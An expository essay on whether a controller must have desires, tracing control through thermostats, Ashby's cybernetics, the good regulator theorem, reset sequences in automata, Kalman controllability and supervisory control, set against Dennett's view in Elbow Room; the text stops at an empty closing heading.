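# Must a controller have desires? Control in cybernetics, in automata theory and in Dennett

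## The question and the terms it needs

A thermostat is a switch that responds to temperature. Suppose one turns a heater on when the air in a living room falls below 19 degrees Celsius and off when it rises above 21. An engineer will say that the thermostat controls the temperature of the room. Most people, if pressed, would say that it doesn't want the room to be warm. If they are right, is the thermostat really a controller, or is the engineer using a figure of speech?

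Two fields define control without mentioning desires. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Peter Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* says that the mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word in 1947 from the Greek for a steersman. The field's leading idea is that organisms, machines and societies regulate themselves using information about the results of their own actions. Automata theory is the mathematical study of abstract machines that pass from one state to another by fixed rules as inputs arrive. One can ask exactly which inputs, if any, would take such a machine from its present state to another state chosen in advance.

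The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Elbow Room* (1984), added that a controller must want the state into which it drives a thing, so it must have desires or something like them. This requirement matters to the book's subject, free will. If everything people do follows from the past and the laws of nature, the past or nature may seem to control us. Danny Reviews' *Elbow Room*, a review of the book, describes Dennett's targets as "bogeymen", imaginary powers that supposedly interfere with our freedom. Neither the past nor nature seems to want anything, so if a controller must have desires, it seems that neither controls us.

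### The parts of a thermostat

The *controlled system* is the thing whose states the controller changes or maintains, here the room. Engineers call it the plant and often include the heater in it. In *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini use "plant" for the process together with the device that acts on it, because the two are usually hard to treat separately. The *controller* is whatever does the controlling, here the thermostat. The dispute is over whether something without desires can be a controller.

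A *state* is a description of a system at one moment, full enough to fix how the system responds to the next *input*, which is anything that acts on it from outside. In a simple model of the room, the state is the temperature, and the heat from the heater is an input. The thermostat's switch turns on when the reading is below 19 degrees, turns off when it is above 21, and otherwise stays as it was. At 20 degrees, the heater is therefore on if the room has been warming up from 19 and off if it has been cooling down from 21. Because the reading alone does not fix what the thermostat does next, a description of the thermostat's state has to include the position of its switch.

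The gap between the two thresholds keeps the heater from switching on or off with every small fluctuation in the sensor reading, as it would with a single threshold at 20. IEEE's *Thermostats*, an engineering overview, calls the gap a dead band and describes the simplest thermostat as a two-position controller, one whose only outputs are "on" and "off".

The *target* is the state, or range of states, that the controller has to bring the controlled system into. For this room it is any temperature from 19 to 21 degrees. The *set-point* is a part or signal inside the controller that stands for the target, and the controller compares the measured temperature with it. On a wall thermostat it might be a dial set to 20, with a mechanism that allows a degree either way.

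Target and set-point are easy to confuse, but a controller's reading can match the set-point while the house or batch it is meant to control is far from the target. The textbook chapter by Franklin and colleagues gives the example of one co-author who had new ovens installed on the other side of the wall from his thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat and he freezes in his study, although the thermostat is working properly. The chapter also repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a certain reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometter under the cold tap while the batch overheated.

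A *disturbance* is an influence on the controlled system that the controller did not produce, such as wind, an open door or a cold night. *Feedback* is information about the controlled system's present state that reaches the controller and alters its next action. The thermostat gets its feedback from its temperature sensor.

A rough model shows how these fit together. Suppose that the heater, left on for ever, would hold the room 40 degrees warmer than the air outdoors. Suppose also that the room drifts towards its resting temperature at an hourly rate equal to a tenth of the distance still to go. In symbols:

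dT/dt = (T_out + 40h − T) / 10

T is the temperature of the room, T_out the temperature outdoors, t the time in hours, and h is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. When it is 5 degrees outdoors, the room takes about 48 minutes to warm from 19 to 21 degrees and about 80 minutes to cool back to 19. When it is 5 below zero, warming takes 80 minutes and cooling 48, but the room still stays between 19 and 21 degrees. *Regulation* means keeping an outcome within the target despite disturbances.

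Even a good thermostat can't control the room's temperature well if the heater is too weak. When it is 25 below zero outside, the same heater can bring the room no higher than 15 degrees, so the thermostat leaves it running all night and the room still doesn't reach the target. Franklin and colleagues observe that a furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day.

### Open loop and closed loop

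The thermostat uses *closed-loop* control, in which the inputs to the controlled system depend on feedback. In *open-loop* control, the inputs are fixed in advance and do not change in response to what happens to the system.

A timer could replace the thermostat, repeatedly running the heater for 48 minutes and turning it off for 80. When it is 5 degrees outdoors, the room with the timer will soon vary between 19 and 21 degrees, and nobody sitting there could tell which device was on the wall. If the outdoor temperature drops to 5 below zero, the thermostat keeps the heater on for longer and off for less time. The timer keeps the same schedule, so the room cools until it hovers around 10 degrees.

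*Introduction*, a set of course notes on control for mechanical engineers, opens by illustrating the same contrast with a shower. One can turn the knob to the angle that worked yesterday and wait. This is open-loop control, and it depends on the assumptions behind the setting. It goes wrong if someone flushes a toilet, if winter has chilled the supply, or if a visitor likes hotter water. One can instead put a hand in the stream and adjust the knob, which works in any shower and requires no knowledge of the pipes.

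Franklin and colleagues put figures on the difference with a simplified cruise control, the device that holds a car at a set speed. In their model each degree of throttle adds 10 miles an hour, and each per cent of uphill slope takes off 5. If y is the speed, u the throttle angle and w the slope, then

y = 10u − 5w.

An open-loop controller sets the throttle to a tenth of the desired speed r, which gives y = r − 5w. With r at 65, the car does exactly 65 on the flat and drops to 60 on a slope of 1 per cent. A closed-loop controller measures the speed and sets the throttle to ten times the shortfall, u = 10(r − y). Substituting that into the first equation and collecting terms gives

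y = (100r − 5w) / 101.

The slope now slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mile an hour, instead of 5. Even on the flat, the car runs slightly below its target speed, at about 64.4 miles an hour, because this controller would give no throttle if there were no shortfall. A stronger reaction to the shortfall would shrink that error, but in a real system, where effects take time, too strong a reaction can make the system unstable. A familiar example is the squeal of a public-address system with the volume too high.

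When the world is exactly as the designer assumed, the open-loop car holds its speed perfectly and the closed-loop car does not. With feedback, though, the car's speed depends much less on those assumptions.

### Three things that "control" can mean

Some disagreements about control arise because the word can mean influencing something, being able to bring it to a chosen state, or keeping it there.

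When the sunshine through a south window changes, the temperature of the living room reliably changes with it. In one sense of the word, the sunshine therefore controls the temperature. Dennett attributed this use to the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, and Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, adopt it for their theory of agency in living things. This notion of control is very weak, and one of their own examples raises a difficulty for it. When someone throws a pair of dice in a deterministic world, the movements of the hand determine how the dice land, yet the thrower has no control over the numbers. If control were only reliable dependence, it would be hard to say why the thrower lacks it, unless "reliable" is meant to exclude a dependence so delicate that nobody could use it.

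In a lecture on free will, Dennett (2019) insisted that causing something is different from controlling it, and used ballistic trajectories and remote control to illustrate the difference. A gunner causes the whole flight of a shell but cannot change it once the shell has left the barrel. A drone pilot receives information about where the drone is and can keep correcting its course until it lands.

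Being able to bring something to a chosen state takes more than influencing it. The sun can raise and lower the room's temperature all year, but nobody can use it to choose a temperature, because nobody can adjust the sun. One can also have the ability without using it. A person with a hand switch on the heater could bring the room to 25 degrees on a mild day but may never do so. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1988), in *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI*, applies this idea to automata. One automaton can put another into state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals from the first would have that effect. It can but won't if the signals it actually sends do not have that effect. What someone can bring about also depends on the controlled system. If it is 5 degrees outdoors and the room starts at 20, no pattern of switching in the model above will take the room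 below 5 degrees or above 45.

Keeping a thing in a state is different again, and engineers have this in mind when they talk about a thermostat. They call a system that holds its output steady against unknown disturbances a regulator. Someone who heats a room to 25 degrees, switches the heater off and goes to bed has brought the room to a chosen state but has not kept it there. A thermostat set to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees does so night after night, but it will not bring the room to 25 until somebody moves the dial.

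Even engineers draw the boundary in different places. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which summarises a chapter of Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray's textbook, defines control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. Taken literally, that leaves out the timer, which has no feedback, and a living body that holds its own temperature steady, which nobody engineered. Franklin and colleagues count open-loop control as control. These differences are about the meaning of the word rather than the facts, but a claim about what every controller must have can be plausible for one meaning and untenable for another. Hardly anyone would suppose that sunshine needs desires to warm a room. The idea that a controller needs desires is more attractive when the definition contains the phrase "a chosen state", because one can then ask who chose it.

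### Desires

In the ordinary sense, a desire is a state that moves its owner to bring something about and is satisfied when that thing comes about. Someone who wants a warm room shuts the window, and her desire is satisfied once the room is warm. Philosophers have theories about what else a desire involves, but this definition is enough to pose the problem.

Engineers' vocabulary does not settle whether a controller must have desires. Franklin and colleagues label one of the inputs in their diagram of a thermostat "desired temperature", and treat "setpoint", "reference" and "desired input" as synonyms. The equations are the same without the word "desired", and the desire it refers to is presumably the householder's.

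Each of the following statements has some plausibility, but they cannot all be true: (1) the thermostat controls the temperature of the room; (2) whatever controls something has desires, or something like them; (3) the thermostat has neither desires nor anything like them. Rejecting the first means saying that engineers speak loosely about nearly everything they build. Rejecting the second means rejecting Dennett's condition, and rejecting the third means finding something like a desire in a sensor and a switch.

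## Control in cybernetics: keeping an outcome within a target range

The first of these statements, that the thermostat controls the temperature of the room, uses "controls" as engineers do, and cybernetics gave that usage a very general form. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) looked for what thermostats, automatic pilots and cyclists keeping their balance have in common. The pattern he found can be shown in a small table of letters.

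### Ashby's table

Two players, D and R, have this table in front of them:

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

D moves first and picks a row. R sees D's move and picks a column, and the letter where the two meet is the outcome. R wins if the outcome is a. Every row and every column contains each letter exactly once, so R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R needs to see D's move to do this, because a player who chose α every time would get b, a or c, depending only on which row D picked.

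D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator that responds to them, and T, the table, for the facts that the regulator cannot change. A disturbance and a response together determine an outcome. The set of acceptable outcomes is the target, which here contains only the letter a. In one of Ashby's examples, a thermostat regulates a tank of warm water. The outcome is the water's temperature, and the target is 36 to 37 degrees Celsius. The disturbances include draughts and a cold flask lowered into the tank, and T is the physics that determines the resulting temperature.

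On this account, a regulator keeps differences among disturbances from causing differences in the outcome. Ashby imagines testing two such tanks for a day before buying one. He would choose the tank whose temperature record showed no trace of the heat and cold that reached it. He adds that the steady temperature must also be the right one. A tank that stayed at 60 degrees all day would also show no trace of the draughts, but it would ruin anything its owner wanted to keep at 37.

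R has an advantage over a real thermostat because it knows D's move before responding. The tank's thermostat detects the cold flask only when the water begins to cool. Ashby calls this kind of control regulation by error. It can't hold the temperature exactly constant, because the temperature has to change before the thermostat responds. But it can keep the water within a range if the response takes effect before the temperature leaves that range.

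### Requisite variety

Suppose R loses the use of γ. D still has three moves and R has only two answers, so R must give the same answer to at least two of D's moves. No column contains the same letter twice, so at least two different outcomes will occur if D uses all three moves. R can still get a against 1 and 2, but only b or c against 3.

The same reasoning works for a table of any size in which no column repeats a letter. Let there be r disturbances and c responses. A given outcome appears at most once in each column, so at most c of the disturbances can lead to it. If R's way of playing lets v different outcomes occur, then v × c must be at least r, which means that

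v ≥ r / c.

For three disturbances and two responses, r / c is 1.5. The number of outcomes must be whole, so there must be at least two.

Ashby uses *variety* for the number of different things in a set, and he usually takes its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Here V_O, V_D and V_R are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Three disturbances have a variety of about 1.58 bits and two responses have 1 bit, which leaves at least 0.58 bits (the logarithm of 1.5) in the outcome. Ashby called this limit the *law of requisite variety*. His example is a press photographer with twenty subjects, each needing a different exposure and distance. The camera must have at least twenty settings for all the negatives to come out equally well.

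The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, but in some tables R cannot reach it. Another of Ashby's tables has nine disturbances and three responses, so at least three different outcomes must occur. Checking that table row by row shows that R cannot keep the number of outcomes below five.

Ashby insisted that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a fact about how letters can be arranged in a rectangle, so no new device could overturn it. But it may not apply to a given regulator, because the condition on the columns may fail. Suppose R gains a fourth response, δ, which leads to the outcome a whatever D does. R can then always play δ without observing D's move. A tortoise's shell works in much the same way, reducing all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. Ashby's more general formula allows for repeated outcomes in a column. If each letter occurs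 k times in any column where it appears, the minimum falls to V_D − log k − V_R.

### From regulation to control

So far R has aimed at a because those were the rules. Ashby then brings in a further party, C, who decides which letter R is to aim for and "whom R must obey". R now needs to know both C's choice and D's move. The same table of outcomes gives R's correct responses:

| D's move | C chooses a | C chooses b | C chooses c |
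|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β | α | γ |
| 2 | α | γ | β |
| 3 | γ | β | α |

Suppose C calls for a, b, a, c, c and a in turn, while D plays 3, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2. R answers with γ, α, β, β, α and α, and the outcomes match the sequence C called for. If D had played differently, R's answers would have changed and the outcomes would have stayed the same. Ashby concludes that perfect regulation by R gives C complete control over the outcome.

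This works only if R can produce every outcome that C might choose as the target. Ashby has another table, with five disturbances and four responses, in which R can always produce a but cannot produce b against some of the disturbances. With that table, R would be a perfect regulator if the target were always a, but C would not have complete control.

Ashby calls C the controller and R the regulator. In his terms, the householder who turns the dial in the living room (C) controls the temperature, and the thermostat (R) regulates it for her. Engineers who call the thermostat itself a controller use the word more broadly.

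The householder who picks the target has desires, as Dennett says a controller must, but Ashby's formalism places no such requirement on whoever or whatever fills that role. In his diagram, C and D are both inputs, and the difference is that R lets C's choices affect the outcome and prevents D's moves from doing so. A clock that turns the thermostat down at eleven every night could take C's place. So could a roulette wheel, and by Ashby's definition the wheel would then have complete control over the outcome. Many people will find that hard to accept, but any good reason for rejecting it would have to come from outside Ashby's table.

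A regulator can also work without C. If the manufacturer has permanently fixed a thermostat's target, nobody gives the thermostat orders, but it still needs a range to keep the temperature within.

Ashby wrote that before anyone can discuss regulation, "we must know what is important and what is wanted". What is wanted varies. A cat must keep itself dry and a fish must stay wet, while one machine has to heat an incubating room and another has to cool a refrigerating room. Throughout the book he assumes that outside considerations have already fixed the goal, and he asks only how to achieve it. He speaks freely of what people or organisms want, but his proofs do not rely on those wants.

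Setting a target can take far less work than regulating. Ashby imagines someone who wants a tank of water brought back to temperature 100 times a day for a year. That makes 36,500 corrections, and each takes one bit because it is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of choice, the thermostat then provides about 36 times as many bits of correction over the year.

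The same distinction applies to Ashby's remark that Hitler's power of regulation over Germany amounted to "1 man-power". This is plausible as a limit on how many different situations Hitler could respond to in person, but a dictator has officials who regulate on his behalf. Someone in C's position needs enough variety to pick out the outcome he wants, and can leave others to deal with each disturbance.

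### The good regulator theorem

A regulator that has to match its responses to disturbances needs information about those disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that it also needs a model of what it regulates. They concluded that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must model its environment.

In their set-up, S is the set of states of the controlled system, R the set of the regulator's responses, and Z the set of outcomes. Each combination of a state and a response leads to a definite outcome, and each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule that assigns probabilities to the responses in each state, so it may in effect toss a coin. Conant and Ashby measure its success by the *entropy* of the outcomes:

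H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The sum runs over all outcomes, and p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and it is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator produces lower entropy. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator responds according to a mapping h from S to R, so whenever the system is in state s, the regulator gives the single response h(s).

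Ashby's game shows why an optimal regulator never lets one state lead to two different outcomes. Suppose the three rows are equally likely states of the system, and R plays to get a, except that in state 1 it tosses a coin between β, which gives a, and α, which gives b. The outcome is then a with probability 5/6 and b with probability 1/6, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If R always plays β in state 1, the entropy falls to zero. The same holds in general, because moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator might still toss a coin between two responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard that as unnecessary complexity. Without it, each state has exactly one response.

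In this theorem, "model" means only the mapping from states to responses. In Ashby's three-by-three table, the mapping looks like a model of some kind because each state gets its own response, so an observer could work out the state from the response. But when δ is available, the rule "always play δ" is also optimal, and no rule is simpler. This rule is also a mapping, but an observer could learn nothing about the state from the response. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), which goes through the proof in detail, notes that such a constant rule can qualify as good.

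John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that even a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. He also points out that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. These objections don't affect the mathematics, but they badly weaken the conclusion about the brain, because a mapping alone doesn't show that a brain represents the world in any interesting sense.

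For the question of desires, the definition of success matters more than the definition of a model. In 1956 Ashby required a regulator to hold the outcome steady and within the right range. Entropy measures only steadiness. A player who always gets a, one who always gets b and one who always gets c all have an entropy of zero, so they are equally successful by this measure. *A Straightforward Explanation* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit (about 177 Celsius). The entropy of the room's temperature is very low, but the thermostat is useless. Conant and Ashby started from a set of good outcomes but dropped it before the proof.

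An ordinary thermostat also fits the theorem poorly because it regulates by error, a method Conant and Ashby thought primitive. They preferred to consider regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before it does any harm. When icy air hits a cow, they wrote, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the nerves in its skin have already registered the cold.

They held that the theorem covers regulation by error too, but the living-room thermostat does not fit it easily. Its heater may be on or off at 20 degrees, so the room's temperature alone does not determine its response. The temperature also keeps moving between 19 and 21, so the thermostat is not optimal by the standard of entropy, yet the householder has no complaint. A reader who commented on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a follow-up to *A Straightforward Explanation*, similarly objects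 that a room thermostat does regulate, at whatever value its user has set, without modelling or learning anything.

### Repairs to the theorem

To repair the theorem, Wentworth first gives the regulator an observation instead of the system's state. He also replaces entropy with expected utility, an average in which each outcome has a number for how good it is. The simplest optimal regulator then responds differently to two observations only if they imply different probabilities for the system's possible states. It behaves as if it works out those probabilities and then decides, though it need not do so internally. Wentworth was unsure whether the result also held for entropy. *A Generalization* proves that it does, even when chance affects the outcome, and stresses that the theorem describes the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure.

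Wentworth adds further conditions to show that a regulator must store a model. Information has to arrive in two rounds. The regulator must keep what it needs from the first round while storing as little as possible, and the second round determines which of many problems it has to solve. For example, a ship's navigator might take a sighting at dusk and learn only at midnight which port to head for. If any change in the probabilities of the ship's possible positions would alter the best course to at least one port, the shortest note that works for every port has to preserve exactly those probabilities. Such a note is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. But the order to head for a particular port comes from outside, as C's instructions did, and the utilities are given as part of the problem.

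In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reintroduce the target as a *good set*, which contains the acceptable joint states of the regulator and its environment. A regulator is good if this set has a non-empty subset that the combined system never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can interpret any such regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as readings arrive.

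The living-room thermostat illustrates this interpretation. Suppose it is 5 degrees outdoors, the switch acts without delay, and the good set is one that Virgo and colleagues use as an example, a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. If the heater is on and the room is between 19 and 21, or the heater is off and the room is between 19 and 25, then one or the other will always be true from then on. An observer can therefore say that when the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is between 19 and 21, and when it is off, between 19 and 25. The belief becomes less precise when the room reaches 21 and the heater goes off. The definition allows this because an updated belief can lose information as long as it does not rule out anything that is still possible.

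The beliefs can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so an observer can attribute only a single, unchanging belief to it. They doubt that anyone should take this interpretation seriously. A detective who rules out one suspect after another is at the other extreme, because the beliefs an observer attributes to her change with what she finds out.

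Virgo and colleagues also describe what the regulator "wants". Their work builds on attempts to formalise Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In their theorem, what the thermostat wants is just the good set, a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The behaviour of the thermostat and the room limits which beliefs an observer can attribute, since those have to change consistently with the readings. The wants only have to include everything the regulator believes possible. Another observer could say that the same thermostat wants the room to be between 10 and 30 degrees, and the theorem would still apply.

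Virgo and colleagues accept this and do not expect the good set to be a physical property of the system. The set may come from the designer's specification if the regulator is a robot, or from a biologist's hypothesis about its evolution if it is an organism. Their theorem, like the earlier versions, concerns what a regulator must register about its surroundings (nothing, in the case of a doorstop) and does not show that a regulator must want anything.

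## Control in automata theory: driving a machine into a chosen state

A regulator keeps an outcome within its target. Automata theory starts with the more basic question of whether any sequence of inputs would bring a machine into a chosen state.

A *finite automaton* has a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs and a *transition function* δ, which gives the next state for each combination of present state and input. A machine in state q that receives input x moves to state δ(q, x). For a sequence of inputs w, δ(q, w) is the state the machine reaches from q after receiving them in order. The switch in the living-room thermostat is a finite automaton whose states are "on" and "off" and whose inputs are temperature readings.

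An automaton is *controllable* if, for every pair of states p and q, some input sequence w gives δ(p, w) = q. Automata theorists usually call such a machine "strongly connected", as Szykuła (2026) does in *Synchronizing Automata*. The thermostat controls the room, and its switch is also controllable in this sense, since anyone with an ice cube and a warm hand can put it into either state.

The mathematician Edward F. Moore used this definition in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the origin of much of the theory. He imagined an experimenter who cannot see inside a machine and tries to find out what state it is in by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. This can be difficult because each input may also change the state. Moore showed that there may be no single experiment that reveals which state a machine started in, even if each pair of its states can be told apart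 by some experiment. The inputs that distinguish one pair of states may lead both states of another pair to the same state.

### A machine with four states

For example, a machine might have four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3, arranged in a circle. Input a moves it to the next state, and from 3 back to 0. Input b moves it from 3 to 0 but leaves it where it is in any other state.

If an operator knows the present state, at most three inputs reach any target. To get from 1 to 0, for example, she presses a three times. If she does not know the present state and can't see the machine, she can still bring it to 0 with the nine inputs baaabaaab:

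| Inputs so far | States the machine may be in |
|---|---|
| none | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| b | 0, 1, 2 |
| ba | 1, 2, 3 |
| baa | 0, 2, 3 |
| baaa | 0, 1, 3 |
| baaab | 0, 1 |
| baaaba | 1, 2 |
| baaabaa | 2, 3 |
| baaabaaa | 0, 3 |
| baaabaaab | 0 |

A *reset sequence* takes every starting state to the same final state. After this one, pressing *a* up to three more times reaches any other target, so twelve inputs are always enough.

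Input a only rotates the set of possible states around the circle. Input b removes one possibility, but only when 3 and 0 are both possible. The operator could remove a second possibility one step sooner with baab, but she would then need ten inputs in all, because the remaining states, 0 and 2, are on opposite sides of the circle. No reset sequence for this machine is shorter than nine inputs.

Without b, there would be no reset sequence, because if the machine could start in any of four states, it could still be in any of the four after any number of a's. The machine would still be controllable, since repeating a leads from any state to any other. Controllability therefore guarantees that a suitable sequence exists for each starting state, but the operator may have to know the starting state to pick the right one.

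A machine can also have a reset sequence without being controllable. An overload leaves a fuse blown whatever state it was in, and no input restores it. *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (Fernau and Rystsov, 2026) notes that any machine with a state it can always reach but never leave has a reset sequence.

A blind sequence is open-loop control, so a disturbance can make it fail. Suppose the four-state machine starts in 2. The first eight inputs bring it to 0, and the final b should keep it there. If someone bumps the table and the machine jumps to 1 just before the final b, it stays in 1. A bump after the final b has the same effect. Pressing all nine inputs again would bring the machine to 0, but an operator who cannot see the machine doesn't know that anything is wrong.

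If she has a lamp that lights whenever the machine is in 0, she can press a until the lamp comes on, which takes at most three presses and doesn't require b. If a bump later moves the machine out of 0, the lamp goes out and she can start again.

If the machine must receive an input at every tick of a clock, she can hold it in state 0, 1 or 2 by pressing b each time. It can also enter state 3, but she cannot keep it there, even with the lamp, because both inputs take it out.

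### Ashby's haunted house

The earliest machine with a reset sequence that Volkov (2008) could find in print comes from a puzzle in Ashby's 1956 book. The owner of a haunted house complains of two ghostly noises, Singing and Laughter, which respond to organ music and incense. The Singing switches on or off from one minute to the next if someone played the organ while the Laughter was silent, and otherwise stays the same. If incense was burning, the Laughter does what the Singing did a minute earlier; otherwise it does the opposite. Both noises are sounding as the owner writes, and he asks how to silence them and keep them silent.

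He should play the organ without incense for two minutes, then keep incense burning and never play the organ again. The first minute silences the Laughter and the second silences the Singing. After that, the incense makes the Laughter copy the Singing, so both stay silent.

A deaf owner could use a reset sequence. Incense alone, neither incense nor organ, organ alone, and incense alone again, for one minute each, would bring the house from any of its four states to silence. If he then kept the incense burning, the house would remain silent. The house can stay in the state its owner wants, unlike the machine on the circle, which cannot stay in state 3.

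### How long a reset sequence can be

By Fernau and Rystsov's test, a machine has a reset sequence if and only if, for every two states, some input sequence takes both to the same state, so it is enough to check the states two at a time. If every pair passes, one can build a reset sequence by merging two of the possible states, finding where the others have gone, and repeating until only one state is left.

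This method also limits the length. A machine with n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a shortest sequence that merges two states never passes through the same pair twice. Each merger therefore takes at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs. Since at most n − 1 mergers are necessary, the total is at most

n(n − 1)² / 2.

For four states this is 18, twice the nine that the machine on the circle needs. A computer can quickly check whether a reset sequence exists, but finding the shortest one is hard in general.

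Jan Černý conjectured in 1969 that any n-state machine with a reset sequence has one no longer than (n − 1)² inputs. The machine on the circle belongs to a family he devised, which has one machine for every n, and each machine needs exactly that many inputs. The conjecture is still unproved, and Szykuła gives the best proven limit for large n as about 0.1654n³. For a machine with 100 states, an older proven limit, (n³ − n)/6 − 1, allows 166,649 inputs, while Černý's conjecture allows 9,801.

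The evidence for the conjecture comes from small machines and special classes. The computer search in *Experiments with Synchronizing Automata* (2016) found no exception among machines with two inputs and up to 12 states, or with three inputs and up to 8. *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (Volkov, 2025) catalogues the classes for which mathematicians have proved it. *The Černý Conjecture for One-Cluster Automata via Annular Spectral Descent* (Zhu, 2026) claims a proof for machines in which repeating one particular input eventually takes every state into the same cycle. The paper is a draft whose proof only its author has verified, and the proof would leave the general case open even if it is correct.

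Černý's machines are unusually slow to reset. Szykuła reports that a machine with n states, two inputs and randomly chosen transitions very probably has a reset sequence, whose length probably grows no faster than √n log n. With only one input, the chance that a random machine has a reset sequence is exactly 1/n.

### Two systems on one input

Suppose an operator has two copies of the four-state machine connected to the same pair of buttons. Each copy is controllable by itself, but once baaabaaab has brought both to state 0, they receive the same inputs and move together, so no sequence will put one in state 1 and the other in state 2. She can still reset them together. Fernau and Rystsov show that even two different machines on shared inputs can be reset together whenever each can be reset alone, by applying a reset sequence for one and then a reset sequence for the other.

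Something similar happens with quantities such as temperature that vary continuously. The engineer Rudolf Kalman, who introduced controllability into control theory around 1960, gave a test for *linear* systems. In these, each number in the next state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the present state and the input:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that describes the state at step k, and u(k) is the input. The matrix A describes how the state would change without input, and B describes the effect of the input.

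Take two separate rooms whose radiators run on a single shared signal. The state consists of two temperatures, measured in degrees above the temperature outdoors, and each step lasts an hour. Let A = diag(0.9, 0.9), which means that each room keeps nine tenths of its extra warmth from one hour to the next. Let B = (1, 1), so one unit of heat adds a degree to both. If both rooms start at the outdoor temperature, their state after two hours is

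x(2) = AB u(0) + B u(1).

The operator chooses the numbers u(0) and u(1), so she can reach any combination of the columns AB and B. If neither column is a multiple of the other, every pair of temperatures is such a combination. A different starting state adds a known amount to the result, and she can choose inputs that offset it.

Kalman's test generalises this reasoning to a state made up of n numbers. It uses the matrix formed by placing the columns B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that its columns include n independent directions. Allowing more than n steps adds no new directions.

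For the two identical rooms, B is (1, 1) and AB is (0.9, 0.9). These vectors point in the same direction, so the rank is 1 and the system fails the rank test. The shared signal warms both rooms equally and cannot affect the difference between them. If the second room keeps only eight tenths of its extra warmth, then A = diag(0.9, 0.8) and AB = (0.9, 0.8), so the rank is 2 and the system passes.

Suppose the target for the second pair of rooms is 2 degrees above the outdoor temperature in the first room and 3 degrees above it in the leakier one. Inputs of −10 and then 11 reach this target. The first input cools both rooms to 10 degrees below the outdoor temperature. Over the next hour they would drift back to 9 and 8 degrees below on their own, but the second input adds 11 degrees, so they end at 2 and 3 degrees above.

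But a radiator can't supply −10 degrees of heat. With heating alone, the leakier room can never become warmer than the other if both start at the same temperature. Kalman's test doesn't account for such limits, because it allows inputs of any size, positive or negative.

The test also does not show whether the system can stay at the target. In the hour after reaching 2 and 3 degrees, the rooms would lose 0.2 and 0.6 degrees, and one signal cannot make up both losses. A steady signal can hold these two rooms at constant temperatures only if the first is twice as far above the outdoor temperature as the second.

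The identical rooms fail the controllability test, but they are easier to keep at a useful temperature, and a householder who wants both rooms equally warm should prefer them. A steady input of 1 holds both at 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature, and if they start at different temperatures, the gap closes by itself.

### Events that a controller cannot prevent

So far the operator has chosen almost every input. Machines in a factory also start, finish and break down in ways that nobody fully chooses. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham dealt with such events in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). In their theory, the controlled system produces events by itself, and a *supervisor* observes them. The supervisor can disable (prevent) some kinds of event but not others, and it cannot force any event to occur.

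Consider a machine that may be idle, working or broken:

| Event | Change of state | Can the supervisor disable it? |
|---|---|---|
| start | idle to working | yes |
| finish | working to idle | no |
| break | working to broken | no |
| repair | broken to idle | yes |

The target is now a *specification*, a set of acceptable histories. Let L be the set of all sequences of events that the machine can produce, and K the sequences that the specification allows. K includes the empty sequence, in which nothing has happened yet, and every beginning of an allowed sequence is itself allowed. Ramadge and Wonham proved that some supervisor can enforce exactly K if and only if the following condition holds:

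If s is in K, e is an event that the supervisor cannot disable, and s followed by e is in L, then s followed by e is in K.

In other words, no unpreventable event may turn an acceptable history into an unacceptable one. Suppose the specification allows the machine to work but not to break down. "Start" is then an acceptable history, but "break", which the supervisor cannot prevent, may come next, so the condition fails. To guarantee that the machine never breaks down, the supervisor must never let it start.

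A specification that forbids the machine to start again after its second breakdown meets the condition, because the supervisor can count breakdowns and disable "start" after the second. When a specification does not meet the condition, there is always a largest part of it that a supervisor can enforce, although enforcing that part may leave the machine idle forever.

Ramadge and Wonham call a specification that meets the condition "controllable", in a different sense from the one used for automata. In their sense, a specification is controllable relative to a given machine and a given set of events that the supervisor can disable. The factory machine is also strongly connected, since some sequence of events leads from any state to any other. But the supervisor cannot drive the machine into the broken state, because it has no way to make the event "break" happen.

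### Where the target comes from

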